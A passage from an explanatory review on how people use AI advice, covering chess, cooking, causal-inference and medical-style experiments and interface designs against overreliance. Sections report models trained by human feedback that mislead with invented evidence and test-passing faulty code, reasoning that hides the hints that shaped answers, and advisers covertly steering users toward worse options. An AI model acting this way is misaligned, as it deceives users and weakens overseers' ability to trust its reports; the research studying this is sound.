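Getting more people to follow the tip did not, by itself, help them finish much sooner. In a follow-up with 1,496 participants, Bastani and colleagues paid some of them to follow the tip in the first two rounds without the chef. Two rounds after the payments stopped, compliance in this group was still 18% higher than among people who had only seen the tip, but the group finished just 0.4 steps sooner. Combining payment with a message that successful players had followed the tip raised compliance by 13% but had almost no effect on speed. How often people accept advice about one step in a longer task is therefore a poor measure of how much the advice helps them.

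The kitchen was a favourable setting for this method because nothing in it happened by chance, the researchers could calculate the optimal strategy, and participants could try the same problem several times. Doctors, by contrast, rarely see the same case repeatedly. The tip also stayed on the screen throughout, so the experiment didn't test how well people would play without it. But participants had to make most decisions themselves, and they found parts of the strategy that they hadn't been told, which is some evidence that they were learning.

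### Acting on advice and choosing its aims

In the passages that appear in Briefly's *The hidden costs of 'helpful' AI*, a March 2026 article in *Nature* uses the chess experiment to argue that, in general, we should check whether people can act productively on an AI's output rather than whether they understand it.

Researchers can apply this test by observing what people do next and how it turns out, without relying on people's ratings of their own understanding, which are often too high. The test also detects failures that a test of understanding would miss. Suppose an AI advises a doctor at a rural clinic with no laboratory to prescribe a drug that requires weekly blood tests. The doctor may understand the reasons perfectly and still be unable to carry the treatment through. An adviser that took the clinic into account might recommend a slightly less effective drug that needs no blood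 tests.

But someone has to decide what counts as acting productively. In chess, the rules define this, and every method in Hamade and colleagues' paper relies on a chance of winning, *w*. The *Nature* article notes that professionals in health care, law and education continually adjust their practices, and argues that a field must stay able to innovate.

Suppose a school uses an AI that recommends lessons, and its developers have chosen lessons that teachers can easily deliver and that raise exam marks. The teachers later decide that pupils need more practice in discussion, which the exams don't measure. The AI will keep recommending the old lessons, which teachers will still deliver successfully. By the test of productive action, nothing has gone wrong. To notice the problem, teachers need to know what the recommendations are meant to achieve, though not necessarily how the model calculates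 them. They also need a way to change that aim.

The model of the user can also slow a profession's progress. Maia learned from past human games, so an agent built around it favours positions that such players can already handle. A similar adviser for teachers would learn from their past lessons, and might not recommend a new method because few teachers had used it. Developers could reduce this problem by retraining the model as practice changes, but practice may change more slowly if the AI keeps recommending what teachers already do well. The kitchen experiment suggests a way around this, since participants who disliked an unfamiliar tip often came to use it well after a few rounds in which failure had minor consequences.

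## Fluent advice from language models

The chess engines and the kitchen algorithm gave people a move or a rule without explaining it. A language model can give plain-English reasons for any recommendation, right or wrong, and people usually find these reasons easy to follow. A clear explanation from a model is therefore weaker evidence that the answer is right than one from a human adviser.

Suppose a human adviser is right 70% of the time and clearly explains 90% of the right answers but only 30% of the wrong ones. Hearing a clear explanation then raises the chance that the answer is right from 70% to 87.5%. Suppose a language model is also right 70% of the time, but clearly explains 98% of its right answers and 96% of its wrong ones. A clear explanation from the model raises the chance only to 70.4%. Someone who has learned from colleagues to trust clear explanations would be far too confident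 in the model's answers.

### Reasons that did not produce the answer

A clear explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer. In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested explanations that had no direct link to the recommendation because a different model wrote them. A conventional statistical model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a defendant would reoffend. GPT-4 then briefly explained how each fact about the person might support the prediction, writing, for example, that ten years of education made a high income less likely.

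The researchers asked GPT-4 to justify the prediction whether or not it was right. The statistical model was right for only 62% of defendants, so GPT-4 justified a wrong prediction for the rest. Some participants saw all the analysis at once and others saw it one fact at a time. Neither group made significantly more accurate decisions than participants who saw only the prediction.

A model's explanation of its answer can also misrepresent how it reached that answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so about 39% of the time. Both models are now several generations old.

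As Fok and Weld argue, an unfaithful explanation can still help if the reader can use it to check the answer. It is much less useful for showing what influenced a recommendation. For example, a chatbot might recommend a pension fund, citing its low fees, when it would have recommended the fund regardless of fees because its operator told it to. A customer can confirm that the fees are low without learning about the operator's instruction or about a better fund the chatbot left out.

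Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour and colleagues on hidden instructions to AI advisers. The 233 participants rated four options for a financial or emotional decision, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work, before and after consulting an AI adviser. One option was designed to be the best. Of the three advisers, one was neutral and two secretly promoted a worse option. One of those two also used established influence tactics.

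The two advisers with a hidden aim multiplied the odds that participants would prefer a worse option by roughly five to eight. In the financial decisions, 87% and 79% of participants still called these advisers helpful, so user satisfaction ratings would mostly have failed to show the problem.

### How training can make wrong answers convincing

Training can also make a model misleading without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce answers that people would approve of. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers, this training can increase approval either by making the model more accurate or by making its mistakes harder to notice.

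Let *a* be the share of answers that are right, *t* the share of right answers that people approve, and *f* the share of wrong answers that they approve. The overall approval rate is

*at* + (1 − *a*)*f*.

Suppose half of the answers are correct (*a* = 0.5), and people approve 80% of the correct answers (*t* = 0.8) and 40% of the wrong ones (*f* = 0.4). They then approve 60% of all answers. Raising accuracy to 75% would raise approval to 70%, but so would leaving accuracy at 50% and getting people to approve 60% of the wrong answers. Training that rewards only approval would reward both changes equally.

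In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models with human feedback on questions about long texts and on programming problems, then asked people to judge the answers within a few minutes. Training made the answers more convincing but not more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

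The trained models sometimes defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried. People with more time might have caught more of these mistakes, but users outside the experiment often have little time to check an answer too.

Hackenburg and colleagues later found a related trade-off in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which tested 19 models in political conversations with nearly 77,000 people. Extra training made some models up to 51% more persuasive, but the methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. However, some of that training aimed directly at persuasion, whereas the models in the 2024 experiment became misleading as a side effect.

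Developers can avoid rewarding convincing mistakes when they have an answer key, as in the mathematics training described earlier, but they have none for questions like which of two reasonable methods to use.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial, *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, which Anthropic published in October 2026. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, which uses data to estimate the effect of something, spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

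Their task was to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand or stop a subsidised advice service for farmers. About 40% of members had joined it. The board wanted the service to raise productivity by about 3 to 4%, but had not defined productivity. To estimate the effect, the analysts had to make four choices, each with two defensible options:

| Choice | One option | The other option |
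|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield for each unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Compare how farms changed after joining with how other farms changed | Compare farms directly, adjusting for their differences |
| Which farms to cover | Those that joined the service | All members |
| How to weight farms | Equally | By how much they produce |

Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese report on the trial. The choices could therefore determine whether the service met the board's target.

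For each of these choices and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option an analyst's agent would favour, without the analyst knowing. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) explains that the agent had hidden instructions to argue for its option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option.

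On the four analytical choices, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Without the agent's influence, they would have matched its coin flips about 50% of the time. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative.

When the agent disagreed with a position an analyst had already taken, the analyst switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when the agent agreed. But the agent stated its preference first in 77% of decisions, and many analysts probably had no view of their own at that point. In 39% of decisions, analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

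Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their choices accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. People asked to justify a method normally give an argument for it rather than say who suggested it, so the analysts had not necessarily hidden or forgotten the agent's role.

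People can also underestimate how much something influenced them when no AI is involved. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The prices influenced both groups' valuations about equally. The students admitted being influenced, but the estate agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement.

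The agent had a weaker direct effect on the final recommendation. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to make a particular recommendation when the agent favoured it, but this difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069). Each analyst made only one recommendation, so there was less evidence than for the four analytical choices.

The agent may also have influenced the recommendation through those earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the preferences it was assigned for those choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or stop the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

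The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering a plan before a study begins makes it harder to choose an analysis that happens to give a striking result. The late registration is a greater concern for the borderline result on the final recommendation than for the 72-point effect on the analytical choices.

The trial also covered only one task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming. The agent was instructed to take sides, so its influence may have been stronger than in ordinary use.

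The agent may have helped with the parts of the task that had a right answer. Eleven other analysts chose to work without AI. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 55% of their analyses contained serious errors in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. The analysts without AI also took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those who used the agent.

Those percentages correspond to 6 of 11 analyses and 3 of 50. The researchers did not randomly assign who worked without AI, so the two groups may have differed in skill or care, and the comparison is only suggestive. Still, the analysts may well have produced sounder work with the agent while letting it make the judgement calls.

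### Whether following the agent was a mistake

Overreliance usually means accepting wrong advice, so the analysts did not overrely on the agent when they chose between defensible options. An analyst who knows little about farming may have no strong reason to prefer one measure of productivity to another, and can save time by accepting a suggestion. People often take suggestions from colleagues in the same way. The trial had no group that worked with an opinionated human colleague, so it doesn't show that an AI agent is more influential than a person would be.

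However, two defensible options aren't necessarily interchangeable. Farmers short of land may care most about yield per hectare, while farmers short of money may care more about yield per unit of cost. The right measure depends on what the cooperative needs, and a coin flip contains no information about that.

The analysts may have found the agent's arguments convincing, or may simply have gone along with them. Either way, the quality of the arguments can't explain why one analyst chose yield per hectare and another chose yield per unit of cost, because the agent argued for a randomly chosen side. Many analysts heard a good case for one option but no comparable case for the other.

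Several harmless-looking choices can also add up. Suppose an estimate starts at 3%, each of the four choices raises or lowers it by 1 percentage point, and the board expands the service if the final estimate exceeds 3.5%. The board then expands the service only if at least three choices raise the estimate, which happens 31% of the time if analysts choose at random.

If an agent favours the higher option every time and analysts follow it 86% of the time, independently for each choice, the estimate exceeds the target in 90% of analyses. If the agent favours the lower option every time, that share falls to 1%. The agent could nearly determine the recommendation without suggesting an indefensible method. A reviewer checking the code for errors would find nothing wrong. Turner (2026) points out in *AI advice and expert judgment* that such judgement calls can change a recommendation even when all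 the code and calculations are correct.

In ordinary use, agents may favour the same options for everyone. The agent in the trial chose the same five options in 91% of runs when it had no assigned preference. If ten teams analyse the cooperative's data independently, they may make different choices and reach different recommendations, and the board would then see that the evidence is not decisive. If all ten follow the same agent, they may agree, and the board could mistake this for ten independent confirmations. A doctor makes a similar mistake by counting an AI's reading of the same evidence as a second opinion.

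*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) suggests that users may not be able to restore some variety by telling an agent their own views. It compared coding agents with human researchers in a study where many researchers analysed the same question. The researchers' estimates varied with their attitudes to immigration, but two agents told to adopt an anti-immigration view barely changed their estimates. This makes the agents less vulnerable to this bias, but different users may therefore get much the same analysis.

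Whether following the agent is a problem therefore depends partly on what others expect from the analyst. Accepting defensible suggestions may be fine if the board only needs a competent analysis, but if the board takes the analyst's signature as evidence of independent judgement, it should know which choices the analyst considered. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents present the best case for each option, or ask for the person's view first.

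### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

It is sometimes best to leave a question unanswered. In the July 2026 experiments described earlier, Marcoccia and colleagues asked participants six questions about films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They deliberately chose questions that the AI would get wrong, yet participants almost stopped leaving questions unanswered when AI advice was available.

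The questions were about small visual details that people rarely describe online, and the model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always gave a made-up answer. In the first experiment, participants could ask the model each question. In the next three, they could ask to see one of its recorded answers, and in the last, the answer appeared automatically.

In the last three experiments, some participants also gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and received nothing for declining. The table shows how often people declined and, where the researchers reported it, how often they were right:

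| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | Declined: without AI | Declined: with AI | Right: without AI | Right: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, advice shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
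| 4, advice shown automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI attempted more questions but got fewer right. Extra guesses can't reduce the number of right answers, so some participants must have missed questions they would have got right without AI. People with AI were also more confident. In experiment 2, when participants weren't paid for accuracy, average confidence was 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it.

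Payment made people somewhat more careful. In experiment 2, it didn't significantly change how often people declined, perhaps because the researchers mentioned it only at the start. In experiment 3, the researchers reminded people of it with every question, and people declined more often both with and without AI. People who could choose whether to see the AI's answer also asked for it less often when they had money at stake.

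When participants had AI available, paying them for accuracy raised the share of right answers by about 5 to 7 percentage points in each experiment. The AI's advice was no better for the participants paid for accuracy, so they must have relied more on their own knowledge or looked elsewhere for the answer. The researchers didn't record whether participants checked other sources.

The payments were still too small to undo the effect of the advice. A rational participant would answer only if they thought they were more likely to be right than wrong. In experiment 4, participants with AI answered 14% of questions correctly, declined 7% and got the other 79% wrong. They lost an average of 6.5 cents per question, while those without AI lost 0.7 cents.

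Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people can't have been delegating sensibly when they became less willing to decline, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that the researchers had selected questions the model failed on. Someone who had found chatbots reliable on other film questions could reasonably have expected a good answer.

Newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered most of the six questions correctly, although all of those tested failed on the hardest one. When advice is usually right, people may do better to answer than to say "I don't know". The researchers haven't yet tested whether people say "I don't know" as rarely when they get such advice.

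### When model-written analysis helps

Written analysis can improve decisions if a system carefully chooses which parts to show. After finding no significant benefit from GPT-4's full analysis, Li and colleagues built a system that selected parts of it. The system used data from earlier participants to learn how each piece affected people's decisions, then showed the pieces most likely to lead to a correct decision.

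In a second randomised experiment, participants who saw this selection made significantly more accurate decisions and followed fewer wrong recommendations than those who saw the analysis presented in other ways. The system also showed them less text. GPT-4 still had no information about how the statistical model had reached its prediction, so people can benefit from reasons written by a language model that may be unfaithful.

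Participants may have made more accurate decisions without becoming better judges of the reasons. To select analysis that leads to correct decisions, a system needs some estimate of which decision is correct, and it may improve accuracy partly by steering people towards that estimate. This helps with the current decision if the estimate is good, but a system with a poor estimate or a different aim could mislead people in the same way.

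Dialogue can also give people reasons that a language model didn't invent. Li and colleagues describe a system by Slack and colleagues in which people ask questions about a prediction in ordinary language. The language model only interprets each question, and the system then supplies an answer from a set that its designers prepared. Such a system is less flexible than an open-ended chatbot, but its fluent answers are less likely to contain made-up reasons.

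In longer tasks, people may have to accept slower progress to benefit from an agent without losing track of its work. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) reports on 20 professionals who thought aloud while using the same AI agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often divided the task into parts and examined the agent's output, even though this meant finishing less.

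Expertise didn't reliably protect the analysts in the coin-flip trial, perhaps because they faced a different problem. An expert can recognise an invalid solution by finding a mistake in it. When an agent recommends one of two valid methods, there is no mistake to find, and the expert has to think of the alternative the agent left out.

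## Changing the form and timing of advice

Many of the analysts in the coin-flip trial heard the agent's preference before forming their own, and they rarely heard the case for the other option. Designers can change both without making the AI more accurate. The table lists the main designs, starting with those that leave the most to the person.

| Design | What the person gets from the AI | When | Problem it targets |
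|---|---|---|---|
| Attention signal | A warning that a decision is critical | Before deciding | Carelessness at important moments |
| Evaluative AI | Evidence for and against each option | While deciding, often on request | Fixing on the AI's answer |
| Two suggestions | The AI's two likeliest answers | Before deciding | Overlooking the alternative |
| Cognitive forcing | An ordinary recommendation | On request, after a wait or after answering | Accepting advice without thought |
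| Adaptive support | Whatever the system selects | Depends on the person and the case | Help that suits some users but not others |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | Nothing | Never | Failing to tell right advice from wrong |

### Alerts without answers

An attention signal alerts a person to an important decision, while an action signal also includes a recommended action. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared the two in full games of chess, with about 300 players, including 36 with master titles, from 55 countries. In some games, the AI showed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it flagged such moments without suggesting a move, and in the rest it gave no help.

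Action signals and attention signals both led to better play than no help. Action signals improved the flagged move more, but players made more mistakes and took longer once they were on their own again. Attention signals also led to stronger play on the moves that followed.

Poulidis and colleagues call the decline after action signals the "uncharted waters" effect. They attribute it to players making less effort and losing their train of thought. Hamade and colleagues studied another possible cause, which is that a strong engine's move can lead to a position that a weaker player can't handle. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by looking at cases where the engine recommended a move that the player would probably have chosen anyway. If play still declined afterwards, reduced effort would be the more likely cause.

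For expert players, attention signals provided over 70% of the benefit of action signals. Novices gained less from attention signals, presumably because knowing that a position is critical doesn't help much if they can't find the right move. Action signals are also better when there is no time to think, such as when a pilot must change course immediately to avoid a collision.

An alert signals to the player that a careful search is likely to be worthwhile, even though it proposes no answer. Its value therefore depends on how well the AI recognises critical decisions. People who get used to reliable alerts may also assume that a decision without an alert is unimportant, and then be careless when the AI misses a critical one.

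### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Tim Miller proposed a design called evaluative AI in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). He wanted to stop people from fixing on the AI's answer and then looking only for reasons to accept or reject it. The system may rule out unlikely options, but it doesn't have to recommend one. The person chooses which options to explore and asks for the evidence for and against each. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) gives the example of a skin lesion. The system might list melanoma and two other plausible diagnoses, with the signs for and against each.

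Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a system for estimating whether a house had a low, medium or high price. It measures how strongly a feature *x* supports an option *h* by its weight of evidence:

ln [*P*(*x* | *h*) / *P*(*x* | not *h*)].

Suppose that 60% of high-priced houses are in a sought-after district, compared with 15% of other houses. Being in that district then has a weight of ln 4, or about 1.39, in favour of a high price. If 10% of high-priced houses are badly built, compared with 40% of others, bad construction has a weight of about −1.39, and the two features cancel out.

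One group of participants saw the AI's recommended price class and the evidence about it. Two other groups didn't see the recommendation: the second saw the same evidence as the first, and the third saw the evidence about all three classes. The third group made the most accurate decisions. They followed the AI's wrong predictions less often than the first group, but rejected its right ones slightly more often.

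The third group could still work out the AI's prediction by adding up the weights for each price class, because the three classes were equally common in the data. But a person who sees the separate weights can leave out any they know to be irrelevant. Le and colleagues give the example of a doctor who ignores dense hair in an image of a skin lesion, even if the model gives it a high weight. The house-price participants had less opportunity to do this, and their comments suggest that they used the evidence more than their own knowledge.

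*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports a less favourable result. Using 20 facts about each person, such as age and education, 375 participants in Germany estimated the chance that each of four people earned more than the median income. The table gives each group's Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, and the AI alone scored 0.178.

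| Help | Brier score | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in score were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising because each participant judged only four cases. But the groups with evidence were clearly slower, and nothing suggests that the extra time helped them. The group that had to request the evidence was closest to Miller's proposal, and only 63% of that group opened it in every round.

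Kornowicz suggests that some participants may have decided the evidence wasn't worth their time. Reading 20 small contributions to a probability is a lot of work, and readers still can't tell from them whether a particular person earns more than the median. The house-price task had only six features, and participants didn't have to ask for the evidence.

Recommendations can also change the kind of mistake people make without changing how many they make. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. The simulated AI was right 70% of the time. Accuracy was about the same whether people had no AI, a recommendation, evidence without a recommendation, or a combination. But all the groups that saw a recommendation had a lower threshold for saying a theme was present. People who saw only evidence had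 about the same threshold as people without AI, but they were the slowest, taking 48.5 seconds per case compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

This lower threshold may have been an improvement, though Benk and Miller call it a "hidden bias". On their scale, where zero is neutral, people without AI had a threshold of 1.16, so they were very reluctant to say that a theme was present. Recommendations with explanations lowered the threshold by 0.34. For a person with a *d′* of 1, this would raise the share of real themes they recognised from 25% to 37%, and the share of false themes they accepted from 5% to 9%. If half the themes were real, accuracy would rise from 60% to 64%. The lower threshold could still do harm where false alarms have serious consequences, as when a forensic analyst names a suspect.

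### Two suggestions instead of one

A system can also show its two most likely answers. Suppose that on 100 hard questions, an AI's first answer is right 38 times and its second is right another 20 times. Someone who always takes the first answer scores 38. Someone who picks the first answer in 85% of the cases where it is right, and the second in half of the cases where that is right, scores 32.3 + 10 = 42.3. But if they pick the second answer in only 20% of the cases where it is right, they score 32.3 + 4 = 36.3 and would do better to always take the first.

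In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, to the questions on which the model was least confident. On 122 test questions, people scored 28.4% without help and 38.3% with the suggestions. The AI alone scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one question from people with the suggestions.

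In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, people improved by 17.4 percentage points on questions that the AI got right. On those it got wrong, they improved by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Participants anchored on the first suggestion and discounted the second, even when the second was right. No group saw just one answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether two are better than one.

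The suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for example by giving people a specific claim to look for in a long text. On tedious questions, people tended to use a suggestion as a shortcut instead of checking it.

Xu and colleagues also tried splitting each question into smaller ones and having people answer those the AI was unsure about. This raised scores by 25 points on questions about long texts, but did not help with questions about whether an AI was behaving deceptively. For these, the model wrote smaller questions about the surface topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, so nobody was asked whether the adviser was acting suspiciously.

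In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues describe a stricter design, in which the AI removes some of the available actions at each step and the person chooses among the rest. They report that people using this system did better than people alone or the AI alone. Users don't have to judge when to trust the system, but they can't choose a good option if the system has removed it.

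### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing keeps the ordinary recommendation but makes it harder to accept without thinking. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" interrupt a doctor's first impression. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions in *To Trust or to Think*. In one, people saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked a button. In another, they answered before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer. In the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion.

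The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. The simulated AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient to remove:

| Help | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 49% |
| Recommendation and explanation shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
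| Recommendation and explanation with cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong about a meal, people with cognitive forcing followed its suggestion 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. People with cognitive forcing still did much worse on these meals than people without AI. The three versions of forcing didn't differ significantly.

Forcing barely changed overall accuracy because people also seem to have rejected more good advice. With forcing, accuracy rose 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, but the figures in the table imply that it fell from about 72% to 67% on the meals where the AI was right.

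This trade could be worthwhile where following wrong advice does more harm than rejecting right advice. But asking people to answer first can make them defend a wrong answer. Le and colleagues cite studies of X-ray reading in which experts who judged the images first were less likely to use the AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate. The doctors in Campagner and colleagues' data, who also answered first, showed the same reluctance.

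Cognitive forcing also made the system less pleasant to use, and participants rated it as more complex. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chose its interface by user ratings might therefore choose one that leads to more overreliance.

Forcing also helped some participants more than others. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct replacements from 2% to 11% among participants with a high "need for cognition", psychologists' term for how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change. However, both groups got much better at the easier step of identifying the ingredient to remove. Participants with a high need for cognition disliked forcing, while the others rated both kinds of design about equally.

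### Support that adapts to the user

Buçinca and colleagues suggested using cognitive forcing only in the few cases where it would probably improve the decision. They later built a system that chooses how much help to give. According to Harvard's engineering school, the system takes account of the person's current skill, their need for cognition and the AI's confidence. It can show a full recommendation, give only part of an explanation or withhold the answer.

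The system learns these choices by reinforcement learning, using feedback on how earlier decisions turned out. Its designers can set it to maximise either the accuracy of the current decision or the person's longer-term learning. It could learn, for instance, to give a novice the full recommendation when the AI's confidence is high, and to give a skilled user no recommendation when it is low.

In two online experiments, with 316 and 964 participants, people chose the best exercise for fictional patients with different health needs. In both experiments, people whose AI support was set to maximise accuracy made significantly more accurate decisions than people who always saw a recommendation with an explanation. In many cases, the person and the AI together also did better than either alone.

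A simpler system might achieve part of this gain. Kornowicz describes a 2023 study by Ma and colleagues in which the AI showed its recommendation only when it was more likely than the person to be right. This approach encouraged people to think for themselves and reduced overreliance. An adaptive system also needs feedback, which is easy to provide for fictional patients with known right answers. A bank that waits years to learn whether borrowers repay could not train one as quickly.

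Each patient in the Harvard experiments was a separate case, so the system could change its level of help without interrupting anything. Air traffic controllers make connected decisions. IJtsma, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support*, tested a system that stepped in when a controller seemed to be making the traffic harder to manage. The system counted "self-complicating" decisions, which solve one conflict between aircraft but create another.

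Eighteen students and staff at Delft University of Technology controlled simulated traffic, and the researchers analysed the results of sixteen. In some runs, the system gave no advice. In the others, it began recommending heading changes after participants had made one, two or three decisions that complicated their own task. Each period of support lasted 30 seconds. At the most sensitive setting, support was active 24% of the time.

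More support made the traffic safer and easier to manage. With the most sensitive setting, participants created about eight extra conflicts per run, significantly fewer than without advice. There were also fewer warnings of imminent conflicts. Participants accepted about 85% of the recommendations.

But their overall workload ratings hardly changed. They reported slightly less mental demand when the system stepped in sooner, but more effort and frustration, and they tended to rate the support as less acceptable. None of these differences was statistically significant, but many participants also complained that the system interfered with their plans. Some had deliberately put two aircraft on conflicting courses because they intended to turn one of them again later. The system had no information about these plans, so it treated the conflicts as mistakes.

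The designers had based the recommendations on controllers' own best practices, such as turning the slower of two crossing aircraft behind the faster one. That made individual recommendations look familiar but didn't help when the person already had a different plan. IJtsma and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for professional controllers, who probably plan further ahead than students. They suggest letting controllers set the level of support, or giving them a clearer picture of the traffic instead of recommendations.

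### Keeping the judgements separate

All of these designs still ask the person to decide what to do with help from an AI. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested an arrangement called the hybrid confirmation tree, in which nobody sees the AI's answer:

1. A person and an AI judge the case separately.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without help, and the answer with two votes wins.

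Nobody has to tell right advice from wrong, but the second person has to be good at the task itself. If each person is right with probability *h*, the AI with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, the three-way arrangement is right with probability

*h*² + 2*h*(1 − *h*)*a*.

When people are right on 70 of 100 cases and the AI is right on 80, this gives a score of 82.6. The person in the earlier example scored about the same with ordinary advice, 82.2, but many real people are less discerning.

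Berger and colleagues compared the tree with ordinary advice on ten existing datasets, covering more than 41,000 human decisions. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting rearrest. The tree was more accurate on all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points across the data as a whole.

Four of the datasets also included a total of 16 conditions in which the AI explained its answers. The tree was more accurate in 11 of them, about equal in two and worse in three. All three of those involved detecting fake hotel reviews, a task at which a human tie-breaker is hardly better than chance.

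The tree did better mainly because people who receive advice tend to keep their own answers:

| When the first person and the AI disagree | Ordinary advice | Hybrid confirmation tree |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right (21% of all cases) | Person switches to the right answer 34% of the time | Second person gives the right answer 71% of the time |
| AI is wrong (13% of all cases) | Person keeps the right answer 80% of the time | Second person gives the right answer 47% of the time |

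By these figures, ordinary advice settles about 17.5 disagreements correctly in every 100 cases, and the tree about 21. But when the AI was wrong, accuracy was about 12 points lower with the tree than with ordinary advice, probably because the cases that mislead the AI often mislead the second person too. An organisation that wants human judgement mainly to catch the AI's mistakes might therefore prefer ordinary advice, despite its lower overall score.

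The tree also requires more human judgements. The first person and the AI disagreed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, so 100 cases required 122 to 149 judgements instead of 100. Some of the tree's advantage may come from these extra judgements. A fairer comparison would also add a second person's opinion to ordinary advice in the same number of cases.

Organisations can make good use of the extra labour by choosing a skilled tie-breaker. In the five datasets where Berger and colleagues could compare people by skill, low performers gained 17 points over ordinary advice when a high performer broke the ties. High performers gained 5.6 points when another high performer broke the ties, but lost 2.9 when a low performer did. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors read every scan and call in a senior doctor only when they disagree with the AI.

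These results come from recombining judgements that people had already made, so nobody has yet shown that the tree works as well in practice. A first reader might take less care if they know that a colleague will settle any disagreement, and a tie-breaker might take more care if they know that a case is disputed.

The tree may also become less useful as AI improves. The AI systems in the ten datasets were right in 77% of cases on average. If people are right 70% of the time and errors are independent, the tree is more accurate than the AI alone only while the AI is right less than about 84% of the time. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the tree would be right 88.9% of the time, because two people who agree on a wrong answer can outvote the AI.

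## What people learn and lose through repeated use

The hybrid confirmation tree, like any other arrangement that relies on a person to catch an AI's mistakes, works only as long as people can judge cases without AI. Most of the experiments described so far lasted a single session, too short for people's own ability to change much, but doctors and analysts may use the same system for years.

People who use an AI repeatedly may learn an idea from its advice and reuse it in other cases, even if the advice made no sense at first. They may also lose skill because they stop practising work the AI now does. Both can happen at once. For example, a radiologist might learn from an AI's marks to look for faint shadows behind the heart, while getting worse at searching the rest of the scan.

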